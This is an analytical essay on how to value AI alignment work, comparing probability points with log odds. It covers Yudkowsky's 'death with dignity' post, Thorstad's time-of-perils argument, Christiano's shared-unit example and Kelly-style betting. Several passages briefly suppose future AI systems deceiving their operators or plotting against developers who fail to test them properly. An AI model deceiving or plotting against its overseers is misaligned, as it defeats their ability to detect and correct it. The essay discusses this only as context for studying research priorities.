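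Because the range is so wide, the result depends heavily on how one averages. The mean cost per basis point in his model is about $94 billion, because it includes cases in which the field achieved almost nothing. Someone who wants to maximise expected points should instead average the points per dollar, which counts cases where the money does nothing as zero and gives about $7 million per basis point.

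*Microdooms* estimates the effect of one more career, using three very simple models:

- If 100,000 workers would reduce risk by 20 points, and returns grow with the logarithm of the workforce, one more career averts 49 microdooms.
- If the current 350 workers reduce risk by 10 points in total, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect, the median worker averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286.
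- If growth from 350 to 10,000 workers reduces risk by 10 points in a straight line, each new career averts about 10.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* concludes that a career in AI safety averts at least one microdoom. It values averting one microdoom at $40 million, counting only people alive today. The highest price in NunoSempere's range is lower, at $12.5 million per microdoom.

The answer follows mostly from the assumption that the field can remove 10 or 20 points of risk. Adding 10 points to the chance of avoiding doom means adding 0.6 bits for someone who starts at 50%, but 6.8 bits for someone who starts at 0.1%. A pessimist has no reason to accept that the same workforce would achieve both. If 350 people together add one bit, each averts about 480 microdooms starting from 50%, and about 3 starting from 0.1%. Three microdooms are still worth $120 million at the essay's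 own price, so the pessimist's work would be worth much more than it costs, even after losing more than 99% of its value.

Some estimates err in the other direction. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumes that each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of the remaining risk. With a catastrophe risk of 0.75%, that is a gain of 0.04 points, or 0.07 bits. With a risk of 99.9%, it is a gain of 5 points, or 5.7 bits. The model therefore makes research most productive when survival is least likely, whereas one would expect research to add little probability at the bottom of a logistic curve. The model is unsuitable for anyone with a very high estimate of the risk.

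Hazem's estimate for a new graduate was deliberately sceptical. He assumed that 90 billion present and future people are at stake and that there is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would otherwise fill the job. He calculated that the graduate would have to donate about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as in the job. A month later he added a correction, because he had wrongly attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual estimate in 2022 was 25%. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

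A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*, an earlier estimate, objected that dividing the field's total effect by its size gives the average effect of a researcher, when one more researcher should add less than that. The commenter thought that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. This seems right if researchers do the most useful work first. But in a hard world, each extra bit of log odds adds nearly twice as many probability points as the one before, which could partly or wholly offset the diminishing returns.

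The gain can also be negative, a possibility most of the models above leave out. Yudkowsky commented under Hazem's post that the whole difficulty is making one's effect positive, since even worthless research does harm by distracting people. If a project is slightly more likely to do harm than good, a larger V lowers its expected value.

### Whether survival has a fixed value

All these calculations multiply the probability points by the same V. That is natural if AI is a single danger followed by a safe future, but it fails if other dangers come later.

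Valuing work by probability points can fail badly in the yearly model that Howes used, where halving a low extinction rate gains far more time than halving a high one. The difference is even larger when both rates fall by the same number of points. Cutting the yearly rate from 50% to 49% gains about two weeks, while cutting it from 2% to 1% gains 50 years.

David Thorstad develops this into a challenge to people who think existential risk is high and also think that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. In the simplest model of *High risk, low reward*, each century that humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

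v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv, whatever r is. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% does as much good as halving it from 2% to 1%, and neither can be worth more than one century of human existence. Removing a fixed number of points d is worth dv/r, so a point is worth a hundredth as much to someone who puts the risk at 20% per century as to someone who puts it at 0.2%.

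Thorstad's result comes from the risk in later centuries. If q is the risk this century and r is still the risk in each later one, the expected value of the future is (1 − q)v/r, and reducing q by d is worth dv/r. The value of the reduction again doesn't depend on this century's risk, and V is v/r, which is 5 centuries of value if the later risk is 20% and 1,000 if it is 0.1%. Pessimism about the arrival of AI therefore doesn't lower the value of a point for someone who expects the centuries after it to be safe.

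This is the main reply to Thorstad, who calls it the time of perils hypothesis. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. He accepts that this could make reducing risk important after all, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk, or 2 points, is then worth 20 centuries if the period ends with this century, 16 if it lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten and 0.4 if it lasts twenty. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with one who faces it for a year. The first should spend a lot on getting through today, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

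Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon. Pessimists usually think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and later technology will be even more powerful. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support the enormous fall in risk that the argument requires. He has more respect for Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that societies spend more and more on safety as they grow richer. But in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists think it comes from technology.

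*High risk, low reward* explicitly sets aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself ends the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. Many people who work on alignment hope for something like this. If they are right, V is close to fixed and very large.

They don't have to be sure of it. If they give a 10% credence to a later risk of 0.1% per century and 90% to one of 20%, surviving this century is worth about 105 centuries in expectation, 21 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Thorstad has replied by accepting the arithmetic and asking how small the credence is. A credence of one in 100,000 lowers the value of reducing risk by five orders of magnitude. That may not settle the matter alone, but he thinks several such reductions together might.

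For alignment, the value of each point depends heavily on why someone expects failure. If it's because this one technical problem is extraordinarily hard, survival would mean the problem had been solved, and V could be large. If it's because governments and companies are reckless, they may well remain reckless afterwards, and each point is worth less. SoGive's figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose humanity could last another 800,000 years and the risk is now one in six per century, with no safe period ahead. Raising its chance of lasting the whole time by 0.01 percentage points would require cutting the risk in every century by more than 16 percentage points.

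V can also depend on how humanity survives. In an example from Forethought's *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but would lock in authoritarian rule and lower the value of the whole future by 5%. Maxipok favours the world government, even though expected value is higher without it (0.99V rather than 0.95V). *Against Maxipok* traces the mistake to an assumption that futures cluster at two extremes, so that almost nothing matters except which cluster humanity ends up in.

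The objection is much weaker when survival is unlikely. An action that raises the survival probability from p to p + d and lowers the value of the surviving future by a fraction c is worth taking if c is less than d/(p + d). Going from 99% to 100% justifies giving up at most 1% of the future's value. Going from 50% to 60% justifies giving up to a sixth, and going from 0.1% to 0.2% justifies giving up to half.

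## Valuing work by log odds and "dying with dignity"

A pessimist who measures the value of alignment work in probability points will get very small numbers. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky suggested that pessimists use log odds instead. He thought it was obvious by then that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since survival was unattainable, he wrote, people should help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, or one dignity point.

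### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky was trying to solve a morale problem. Near the bottom of the logistic success curve, doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%", and it is hard to keep working for so small a gain. The zeros are rounded, since doubling a chance of exactly zero would achieve nothing by any measure.

One of his examples was the work of Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought that, at the current rate of progress, Olah's methods would at best let someone at an AI company warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what they could do about it, hear that nobody knew, and carry on because competitors were close behind. Everyone would still die, but humanity would die with more dignity than if nobody had looked. It would gain even more dignity if the managers took the warning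 seriously and stopped, even if another company made the same mistake a year later.

These things count as dignity because each makes survival slightly more likely. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would add up to survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, followed by more bad news. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, three bits raise it to 0.8%, and about ten raise it to even odds.

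He also wrote that anyone who adds one dignity point to humanity's total earns a hundred of their own. He gave no reason for the figure, which has nothing to do with log odds. It indicates how proud people should be of a contribution that probably won't change the outcome.

Under this definition, giving up isn't dignified, because it does nothing for the log odds. Neither is panicking in public, which makes people who see the danger look foolish, or lying to keep others calm, which destroys trust that everyone would need if a real opportunity came along. Yudkowsky also warned against betting everything on a convenient assumption, such as the belief that one's own clever scheme will work.

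Much of this advice depends on the possibility of a pleasant surprise. Yudkowsky thought that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something turned out easier than expected and people were in a position to take advantage, though he added that surprises more often make things harder. Suppose a pessimist sees a 1% chance of a surprise that would raise the survival probability to 10%, and no chance of survival without it. Her pooled survival probability is 0.1%. If her work has already added one bit when the surprise comes, humanity's chance will be 18.2% instead of 10%, a difference she can imagine caring about. But her pooled probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.18%. Her 0.1% already included the possibility of good news, so thinking about it doesn't make her work more valuable, though it may make the value easier to see.

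### How much of it was a joke

The post's April Fool's timing made it hard to tell how much of this Yudkowsky meant. The title announced "death with dignity" as a new strategy of MIRI, where he works. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, or rather that it is a preview of what he might have to say later if matters got that desperate. One commenter said they would count this answer as a lie if he really was so pessimistic.

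Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, cleared up most of the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of the institute's leaders, both endorsed. As far as Bensinger knew, only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes, and the rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion. Yudkowsky was extremely pessimistic, and had found it motivating to aim for small improvements in the odds without becoming attached to success. He recommended the same attitude to others who shared his pessimism, partly to guard against wishful thinking. MIRI did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity and had not given up on reducing the risk. Bensinger had complained about the title before publication, and still thought it was a mistake afterwards.

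The "0%" was not literal either. Bensinger took it to mean a chance too low to estimate well, and low enough that a lot of progress could still leave it in single digits. He would have been shocked if Yudkowsky had meant one in a billion. Yudkowsky mentions that a scheme with about a 0.1% chance of success would count as an improvement, so his own figure was presumably lower.

He had also been using the phrase for months. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, an online list, collects passages from six conversations published between November 2021 and March 2022. In the earliest, someone asked Yudkowsky what he would have alignment researchers work on if he could decide for them. He said he didn't know, but that they could hope for a miracle that broke his model of the situation. He added that preparing for one probably looked like trying to die with more dignity, because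 that would leave people better able to use a miracle. So he had published the argument about surprises almost five months before April Fool's Day. None of the passages defines a unit of dignity, so the connection with log odds may have been new in April.

### Why effort matters more on the steep part of the curve

Yudkowsky did not use log odds to decide how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and had burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard. He did not regret this, because the times when the success curve is steeper are more important.

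The curve is steeper in the middle only if one plots probability; in log odds, no time is more important than any other. Suppose a month of hard work adds a tenth of a bit. Starting from 50%, it raises the survival probability by 1.7 points, and starting from 0.1%, by 0.007 points. Either way, it adds a tenth of a dignity point. Someone trying only to maximise dignity would have had no reason to exhaust himself at 50% and take time off at 0.1%. Yudkowsky's decision makes sense if he was counting in probability points.

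It also matches his 2017 dialogue, in which Coral advised giving up on Mr. Topaz even though the tips would have added more than two bits. In 2022 the hopeless project was humanity's survival, and no other project could take its place, which explains much of the change in tone.

In the discussion under the post, one commenter said that people should aim for absolute probability in the long run but for bits in the short run, at least until they are past the flat region at the bottom of the curve. The commenter considered the emotional stance useful because it makes the best long-run policy feel rewarding now, provided that the short-term reward leads people to take the same actions as that policy would. On this view, probability points are still the goal, and the case for bits depends on how they affect people's motivation and judgement.

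### Whether bits are more motivating

People who work for humanity's survival but expect humanity to fail are working for a reward they will almost certainly never get. Yudkowsky thought it unwise for people to put all their emotion into such a reward, and offered dignity as one they could obtain. One commenter described this as replacing a goal outside people's control with one they could control, and thought most people would find the new goal much more motivating.

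I̶t is not clear that a bit is within anyone's control.

If 350 researchers together add one bit, each adds an average of 0.003 bits. That seems no more inspiring than the equivalent 0.0003 percentage points when the chance of survival starts at 0.1%. Perhaps Yudkowsky multiplied personal dignity by a hundred because individual contributions are so small. The researchers also can't see the bit they add, because nobody can observe the odds of survival.

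The most popular kind of objection was that his framing would make people work less. The commenter AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally equivalent to giving up. AI_WAIFU did not expect to fight nearly as hard for that goal and, if humanity survived, did not want to look back on having adopted it. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues liked both the post and the reply, and thought that Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation. The colleague thought people should try both attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

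In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish granted for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that we should maximise the log odds of survival. He still found the "dying with dignity" mindset depressing and didn't expect it to help him do that. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's view, because by his own definition an attitude that makes people less effective is undignified.

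But Ladish objects only to the word "dignity", not to measuring work in log odds. "Death with dignity" is also a common name for assisted dying, so the phrase hardly suggests fighting to survive. The commenter Vaniver said that even if everyone at MIRI kept coming to work, aiming to die with more dignity instead of to win the future felt in some senses like giving up. Another commenter thought that "heroism", or just plain log odds, would motivate people better and be no less accurate. Pessimists who dislike the name can drop it and still measure their work in log odds.

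Some readers said the post motivated them to work on alignment, while others said it discouraged or distressed people. One said that the post, together with a report on another alignment strategy, had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem themselves. About a year later, a commenter guessed that most people who had recently entered the field might have done so mainly because of the post. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thought this quite unlikely. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, didn't know about "most", but said that newcomers cited it to him more often than any other post. A commenter called Mawrak had no motivation to work on a problem while doomed to fail. Another had heard from three people who lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about the post. A reader named Devin blamed it for several months of bad mental health and believed that many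 others had suffered similarly.

These reports are weak evidence about the effect of counting in bits. People were reacting to the news that a well-known researcher thought they would almost certainly die, which is equally bad in either unit. A test of the motivation argument would take people who already believe that survival is very unlikely, have some of them count in points and others in bits, and compare how many in each group keep working.

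### Judging dignity instead of probability

People have little practice at telling a chance of 0.1% from a chance of 0.2%. Someone whose estimates are often off by a factor of three in either direction can't tell by comparing two of them that a project has doubled the chance of survival. One commenter wanted people to break ethical rules if doing so improved humanity's chances by even one in 100,000. Another replied that most people misjudge such small effects, and are often wrong even about whether the effect is positive.

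It may be easier to judge which of two plans is more dignified than to compare their expected utilities. Yudkowsky claimed that people who grasp the emotional connotations of "dying with dignity" can get the same answers as from a careful expected-utility argument, but much faster. For instance, they don't need to estimate how much trust would be lost by deceiving the public for the good of humanity to see that it would be undignified.

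Yudkowsky used the word this way in one of the conversations on the 2021–22 list, where he ranked AI developers by how badly they might fail to notice that a system was plotting against them. Some developers would train the system on the situations they should have kept for testing. Others, with less dignity, would test it properly, see it behave badly and go ahead anyway. The developers with the least dignity would never have thought of using separate situations for training and testing. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, and it's hard to see how he could have, since he expected all of these developers to fail.

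The ranking makes sense in log odds, because a developer who runs a test has some chance of heeding the result. But in the ordinary sense of "dignity", many people would swap the last two, because ignoring a failed test seems more shameful than not having thought of one. So people who rank these cases by "dignity" will get the right order only if they are already thinking about the odds.

Devin made a similar objection with two imaginary worlds. In both, a few people work hard and everyone dies. In one, their work turns out to be misguided or even harmful, and in the other it goes in the right direction and humanity almost survives. Devin found the two worlds equally dignified. If other people share this reaction, they are judging dignity by effort and good intentions, which will mislead them whenever sincere effort does no good.

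Some of Yudkowsky's own language encourages this. He wrote that it would look better on humanity's tombstone if somebody had heroically warned the managers before they went ahead. How much the warning adds to the log odds depends on how often managers in that position listen, and he expected them not to.

A ranking also doesn't measure how large the differences are. A funder who knows only that one plan is more dignified than another doesn't know whether the difference is a tenth of a bit or five bits, and so can't tell whether it justifies the extra cost. Christiano tentatively thought that counting in bits gives people better intuitions about the size of effects, which is a reason to estimate bits directly, without going through dignity.

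One could test the argument in fields where the outcomes are known, such as spaceflight or computer security. Judges who didn't know the outcomes would rate how seriously each team had taken its problem, and separately estimate each team's chance of success. If the ratings predicted success better than the estimates did, that would be some reason to trust people's sense of dignity where they can't estimate probabilities.

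### A unit that optimists and pessimists can share

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked the idea of valuing actions in bits. He thought that people with very different views about alignment would find it much easier to agree that something gained one bit than that it halved the risk. In his example, he is an optimist who puts the risk of doom at 20%, and Yudkowsky is a pessimist who puts it at 99%. Researchers then find a practical way to make sense of what an AI knows even when its concepts are alien to humans, solving a problem that both men consider incredibly important.

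| | Optimist | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk before | 20% | 99% |
| Risk after | 10% | 98% |
| Share of the risk removed | 50% | 1% |
| Gain in probability points | 10 | 1 |
| Gain in bits | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The two gains differ by a factor of ten in points but are nearly equal in bits. Christiano concluded that people were mixing up two questions: how much a result helps solve the problem, and whether humanity is so doomed that it doesn't matter. He thought the real disagreement was about the second, and that bits mostly measure the first. Thomas Kwa then contributed the threshold model to the discussion, which explains why the gain in bits needn't depend on how hard one thinks alignment is.

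Christiano made up all four risk figures, so they can't show that a real optimist and a real pessimist would agree. He also imagined that the success would be evidence that other alignment problems were easier than people had thought, so part of the fall in risk reflects good news about those problems, for which the researchers deserve no credit.

Another commenter compared alignment to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 rules out nine in ten possibilities, which is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An optimist who thinks the lock has three dials believes 6.6 bits remain, and a pessimist who thinks it has ten believes 29.9 remain, but they agree on the progress so far.

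The lock also shows why points can be a poor way to give credit. Suppose it has three dials, three people find one digit each, and they get only one guess at any digits they haven't found. Their chance of opening the lock goes from 0.1% to 1%, then to 10%, and then to 100%. The first person contributes 0.9 points and the last contributes 90, although every digit was equally necessary and they could have found them in any order. Log probability, rather than log odds, treats the three equally, as it does in any problem where several things must all go right. The gains in log odds are 3.3 bits for the first digit, 3.5 for the second and infinitely many for the third. But the two scales nearly agree when the chance of success is low, as it is for a pessimist, who is still looking for the first digit.

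In another example, which doesn't use logarithms, a plane has crashed in the ocean, and the survivors know that the shore is to the west but not how far away it is. An optimist thinks it is just over the horizon, and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away. They can still agree on how far they have swum and that they should swim west as far as they can.

They agree on what to do only because swimming is their only option. Suppose they could instead stay with the wreckage and save their strength in case a rescue plane comes. The optimist should still swim, but the pessimist should probably stay, even though they would agree on the length of every mile.

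A common unit might help even within one organisation. The five MIRI researchers who answered a survey that Bensinger ran in 2021 put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. If all five judged a project to be worth one bit, the most optimistic would value it at 16.7 points and the most pessimistic at 1.9. Anyone reporting the project's value in points would have to say whose risk estimate they used, which they could avoid by using bits, as long as the five did agree that the project was worth one bit.

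Raymond Arnold, who also helps run the forum, and some people he had talked to were confused about what log odds could do that other ways of stating a probability couldn't. He asked whether Christiano had been in conversations where log odds helped. Arnold appreciated the replies explaining the mathematics, but they used invented examples. He also said he hadn't seen any argument about humanity's chances that was rigorous enough to make the mathematics useful. Christiano's figures illustrate this worry. If the pessimist's 98% is rounded to the nearest whole number, the gain could be anything from 0.6 to 1.3 bits, even if the 99% is exact.

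A deeper problem is that people who disagree about how hard alignment is often disagree about which results count as progress. The commenter who used the lock analogy suggested that both sides could welcome training on human feedback as useful, because it saves people from having to write down what a system should aim for. Yudkowsky argued in the post that training a system to appear friendly won't make it want to be friendly once its abilities extend far beyond its training. He could reasonably answer that human feedback helps with a different problem. He also thought that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in real life. In November 2021 he had said that almost everyone in the field was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would predictably be useless for superintelligent systems.

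In these cases one person thinks the work made one bit of progress and the other thinks it made none, and measuring more exactly wouldn't settle whether it brought a solution closer. Bits are a common unit for people who broadly agree on how alignment could be solved but disagree about how far away the solution is. Christiano and Yudkowsky, the two people in the example, disagree about both.

One could check how often optimists and pessimists agree by asking them in advance how much a particular result would change their estimates of survival. Suppose the result would take an optimist's estimate from 80% to 90%. A pessimist who starts at 1% and expects to move to 2.2% agrees with the optimist in bits, and one who expects to move to 11% agrees in points. Agreement in bits would not be very surprising, because by Bayes' rule two people who agree on how strongly a result counts as evidence will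 shift by the same number of bits, whatever they believed before. To find out whether they agree about the value of the research, one would have to ask them how likely survival would be in the same world if nobody had done the research.

People who agreed completely about bits could still disagree about how much each bit is worth. Vaniver pointed out that people can measure their wealth in dollars without caring equally about every dollar.

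## Whether expected log odds is a coherent goal

Someone who cares equally about every bit wants to maximize humanity's log odds of survival. This goal is coherent if she works from a single pooled survival probability, because log odds rise whenever probability does. In the 2022 discussion, one commenter asked whether playing for dignity would ever lead to different choices than Bostrom's maxipok. Another read it as maxipok with some extra assumptions, including that most plans that seem to offer a small but attractive chance of success are wishful thinking.

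Maximising the probability of survival and maximising expected log odds can favour different plans when a plan could leave humanity with any of several survival probabilities. Averaging those probabilities and then taking the log odds ranks plans in the same order as the average probability does. Expected log odds is instead the average of the log odds of each probability, and maximising it can mean choosing a plan that makes survival less likely.

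### A lottery over survival probabilities

Another commenter in the thread called dignity an interesting but incoherent goal, and gave an example with two plans. The first gives humanity a certain 0.5% chance of survival. The second is a lottery. It might rely on an assumption about neural networks that has a 50% chance of being true, and give humanity a 1% chance of survival if the assumption is true and 0.1% if it is false, for an average of 0.55%. If 20,000 civilisations like ours chose the lottery, about 110 would survive, compared with 100 if they all chose the first plan.

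If Clara maximises expected log odds, she scores the lottery the same as a guaranteed 0.32% chance of survival, so she chooses the other plan. When survival is likely, she makes the opposite mistake and overvalues lotteries.

| Plan | Pooled survival probability | Expected log odds | Certain probability with the same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% for certain | 0.5% | −7.64 | 0.5% |
| Even chance of 0.1% or 1% | 0.55% | −8.30 | 0.32% |
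| 95% for certain | 95% | +4.25 | 95% |
| Even chance of 90% or 99% | 94.5% | +4.90 | 96.8% |

Clara avoids the lottery in the first pair of plans and chooses it in the second, and both times she ends up with the lower chance of survival.

The reason is the shape of the log-odds function. Its second derivative is

L″(p) = (2p − 1) / (p²(1 − p)² ln 2)

which is negative below 50% and positive above it. Below 50% the function is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve runs underneath it, so an average of two log odds is lower than the log odds of the average probability. Above 50% the function is convex and the inequality reverses. The commenter put the effect down to the logarithm being convex, but the logarithm is concave everywhere. Someone who averaged log probabilities instead of log odds would dislike uncertainty at every level, and would treat the lottery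 between 90% and 99% as worth 94.4%.

Expected log odds are also very sensitive to extreme probabilities. Suppose Clara is 99% sure that a plan gives humanity a 50% chance of survival, and has a 1% credence that it gives a one in a trillion chance. Her expected log odds are the same as for a known 43% chance. If she changes the one in a trillion to one in a trillion trillion, the equivalent chance falls to 37%, although the change makes no practical difference to survival. And if she gives any credence to a world where survival is strictly impossible, her expected log odds are minus infinity whatever she does, so she can't use them to rank her options.

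### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The commenter's charge of incoherence refers to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They considered an agent choosing between gambles and proposed four axioms, or conditions on her preferences:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- Her preferences don't go round in a circle.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
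- If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when each is only one part of a larger gamble that is otherwise the same.

An agent who meets these conditions behaves as if she had given every outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility. As *The Bayesian Mindset* explains, theorems of this kind don't require her to calculate anything. People who don't act as if they were maximising an expected value will make decisions that are inconsistent, self-defeating or at least odd, such as choosing A over B but switching to B when C becomes available.

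If survival and failure are the only outcomes, Clara's goal is incompatible with the theorem's axioms. When survival has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, a plan's average utility is its pooled survival probability. Any other utilities that put survival above failure would rank plans the same way, so everyone who obeys the axioms and prefers survival must rank plans by that probability.

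Money is different because there are many possible amounts, and an agent can give them whatever utilities she likes. *Weird Things About Money* points out that someone who maximises the average logarithm of her wealth violates none of the axioms, since she can treat the logarithm as her utility. But an amount of money is an outcome, whereas a survival probability of 1% describes a gamble with two possible outcomes: humanity survives or it doesn't.

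Clara could try to treat humanity's having had a decent chance as an outcome she cares about, whether or not humanity survives. Her preferences would then obey the axioms, as long as she avoids the infinities. But she would want something besides survival, and would sometimes accept a lower chance of survival to get it.

Clara would also have to choose when to calculate the score, because the log odds will be infinite once very capable AI has arrived and the outcome is known. Even before then, her score depends on the date. Suppose researchers will test the assumption about neural networks next year. If she calculates the score before the test, the lottery is a 0.55% chance of survival, which scores −7.50 bits, higher than the certain plan. If she waits until after the test, the lottery's expected score is −8.30 bits, lower than the certain plan, even though humanity's chance of survival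 under the lottery is the same in both cases.

*On expected utility, part 2* argues that preferences shouldn't depend on whether gambles are offered one at a time or all at once. Someone holds a ticket that is certain to save one life. She pays a dollar to swap it for a coin flip that saves five people on heads and nobody on tails. The coin lands heads, and she pays another dollar to swap the five lives for a second flip, which saves fifteen on heads and nobody on tails. If she would make both swaps, she is following a plan that saves fifteen people if both coins land heads and nobody otherwise. It would be strange for her to reject the same plan, offered all at once, because a 75% chance of failure sounds too high.

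The commenter raised a related problem about kinds of uncertainty. Whether humanity survives might depend on physical chance, or it might follow from mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet. A probability maximiser can ignore this distinction because she pools all her uncertainty. Clara, who counts in log odds, has to say which uncertainty belongs inside each survival probability and which she averages over afterwards. If the outcome is settled in advance and we just don't know it, every possible world has a survival probability of 0% or 100%, and her average is undefined.

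### Paying to avoid information

Free information can't hurt someone who maximises the probability of survival, because she can always ignore it, but it can hurt Clara. If she has chosen the lottery, she expects to lose 0.80 bits by learning whether the assumption is true, even if nobody can act on the answer. To prevent a test of the assumption, she would let humanity's chance of survival fall from 0.55% to almost as low as 0.32%.

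Clara may also refuse useful information. Suppose a positive result would let researchers concentrate on the right method and raise the 1% to 1.3%. The test would raise the pooled survival probability from 0.55% to 0.70%. She would still refuse the test, because her expected log odds would be −8.11 with it and −7.50 without it.

This result is awkward for a measure of dignity, because someone who maximised expected log odds would sometimes have a reason not to test their systems properly. Yudkowsky ranked the developers who never thought of proper testing as the least dignified of all.

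When survival is likely, Clara wants information even if she can't use it. In the lottery between 90% and 99%, finding out which figure is right raises her expected log odds by 0.80 bits, so she would accept a loss of up to that amount in both cases to find out. A loss of 0.79 bits would lower the 90% to 84% and the 99% to 98.3%, raising the pooled risk of failure from 5.5% to 8.9%.

Even a pessimist who never avoids a test will find expected log odds a discouraging measure of progress. As long as her estimates stay below 50% and she updates honestly, her expected future probability equals her current one, but her expected future log odds are lower than her current log odds. She should therefore expect to lose dignity as news comes in, even if everyone does their work well.

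### Staking fractions of a bankroll

One commenter in the thread defended counting bits in the short run by comparing it to how a gambler should manage her bankroll. If she expects more bets later, she should refuse to stake all her money on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it. She should stake only a fraction each time, even though staking everything has a higher average payoff.

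The usual rule for choosing the fraction is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll. For the 51% bet, the Kelly stake is 2%. *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* analyses a more favourable game. A player starts with $100 and bets on 100 flips of a fair coin, getting back three times her stake on heads and nothing on tails. If she stakes half her money each time, her money doubles on heads and halves on tails, so 50 heads and 50 tails leave her with $100. If she stakes a quarter, which is the Kelly stake, the same flips leave her with about $36,000. To maximise her average winnings, she should stake everything on every flip, but she will go broke unless all 100 land heads.

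According to the reply, aiming to increase log odds makes sense under three conditions: there will be more chances to gain log odds, there will be no later chance to gain a large amount of probability at once, and further gains will eventually be worth less, if humanity gets that far.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose humanity's chance of survival would be 0.1% without further work. At each opportunity, people can either double the odds for certain or take a gamble that is equally likely to multiply the odds by 3.6 or halve them. The gamble is better on average, multiplying the odds by 2.05, but it adds only 0.42 bits of log odds in expectation, while the certain option adds one bit.

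| Number of opportunities | Survival probability if people double the odds every time | Survival probability if they gamble every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.200% | 0.205% |
| 3 | 0.79% | 0.83% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 13.7% |

With ten opportunities, someone who always took the option with the higher immediate probability would start by gambling, and if she kept gambling, she would do much worse than someone who counted bits. Most of the gamble's advantage comes from lucky runs that end with odds of 50 to 1 or more, far beyond the point where extra odds add much to the chance of survival. With only one or three opportunities, humanity never gets near that point, and the gamble is better. Counting bits is therefore right only if enough opportunities remain. Calculating each plan's final survival probability gives the right choice in all three cases.

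So repetition alone doesn't justify playing for log odds. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* makes the same point about money. If bets are independent, the expected final bankroll is the product of the expected gains at each step, so someone who only wants to maximise her expected wealth should stake everything however many bets are left. A long series of bets also doesn't always push other goals towards the logarithmic one. The economist Jan Mossin showed that for some other goals, as for the logarithm, the best choice on each bet is the same whether or not more bets will follow.

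Goals with a threshold can even favour risking everything. In an example from the same essay, someone needs $5 for the bus and cares about nothing else. If she has $2.50 and a stranger offers double or nothing on a fair coin, she should bet all of it, since $2.50 won't cover the fare. A pessimist with one opportunity left may be in a similar position.

The commenter who had called the goal incoherent replied to the bankroll defence that anyone who really expects to keep gaining log odds should already be more hopeful, because a good forecast includes expected progress. In the model, 0.1% was the chance of survival without further work, so if ten doublings of the odds are certain to come, the probability today is 51%. Yudkowsky's near-zero figure, by contrast, was a forecast that already included a handful of successful projects.

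This limits how much the defence can help him. Someone whose honest forecast is 0.1% can assign at most a 1% chance that it will ever rise to 10%, and at most a 0.2% chance that it will ever reach 50%. If she thought either was more likely, her forecast would have to be higher now. The commenter allowed that the argument is so abstract that people with a more concrete picture of the causes at work might not update this way.

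The same commenter agreed that log odds can be a good heuristic and compared them with search methods that reward partial progress. WalkSAT, an algorithm for satisfying many constraints at once, changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of violated constraints, even though only a solution that violates none is useful. Researchers who train AI systems to play games sometimes reward them for each level they clear or key item they find, even though the aim is to finish the game. Partial rewards help guide a search before it reaches its goal, but they can also mislead it. WalkSAT makes some moves at random because steadily reducing violations can lead to a dead end where changing any single variable increases them.

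### Ten one-bit projects

Suppose the probability of survival starts at 0.1% and ten projects each add one bit of log odds. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to 50.6%.

| Project | Survival probability before | Survival probability after | Gain in probability points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| Seventh | 6.0% | 11.4% | 5.3 |
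| Ninth | 20.4% | 33.9% | 13.5 |
| Tenth | 33.9% | 50.6% | 16.7 |

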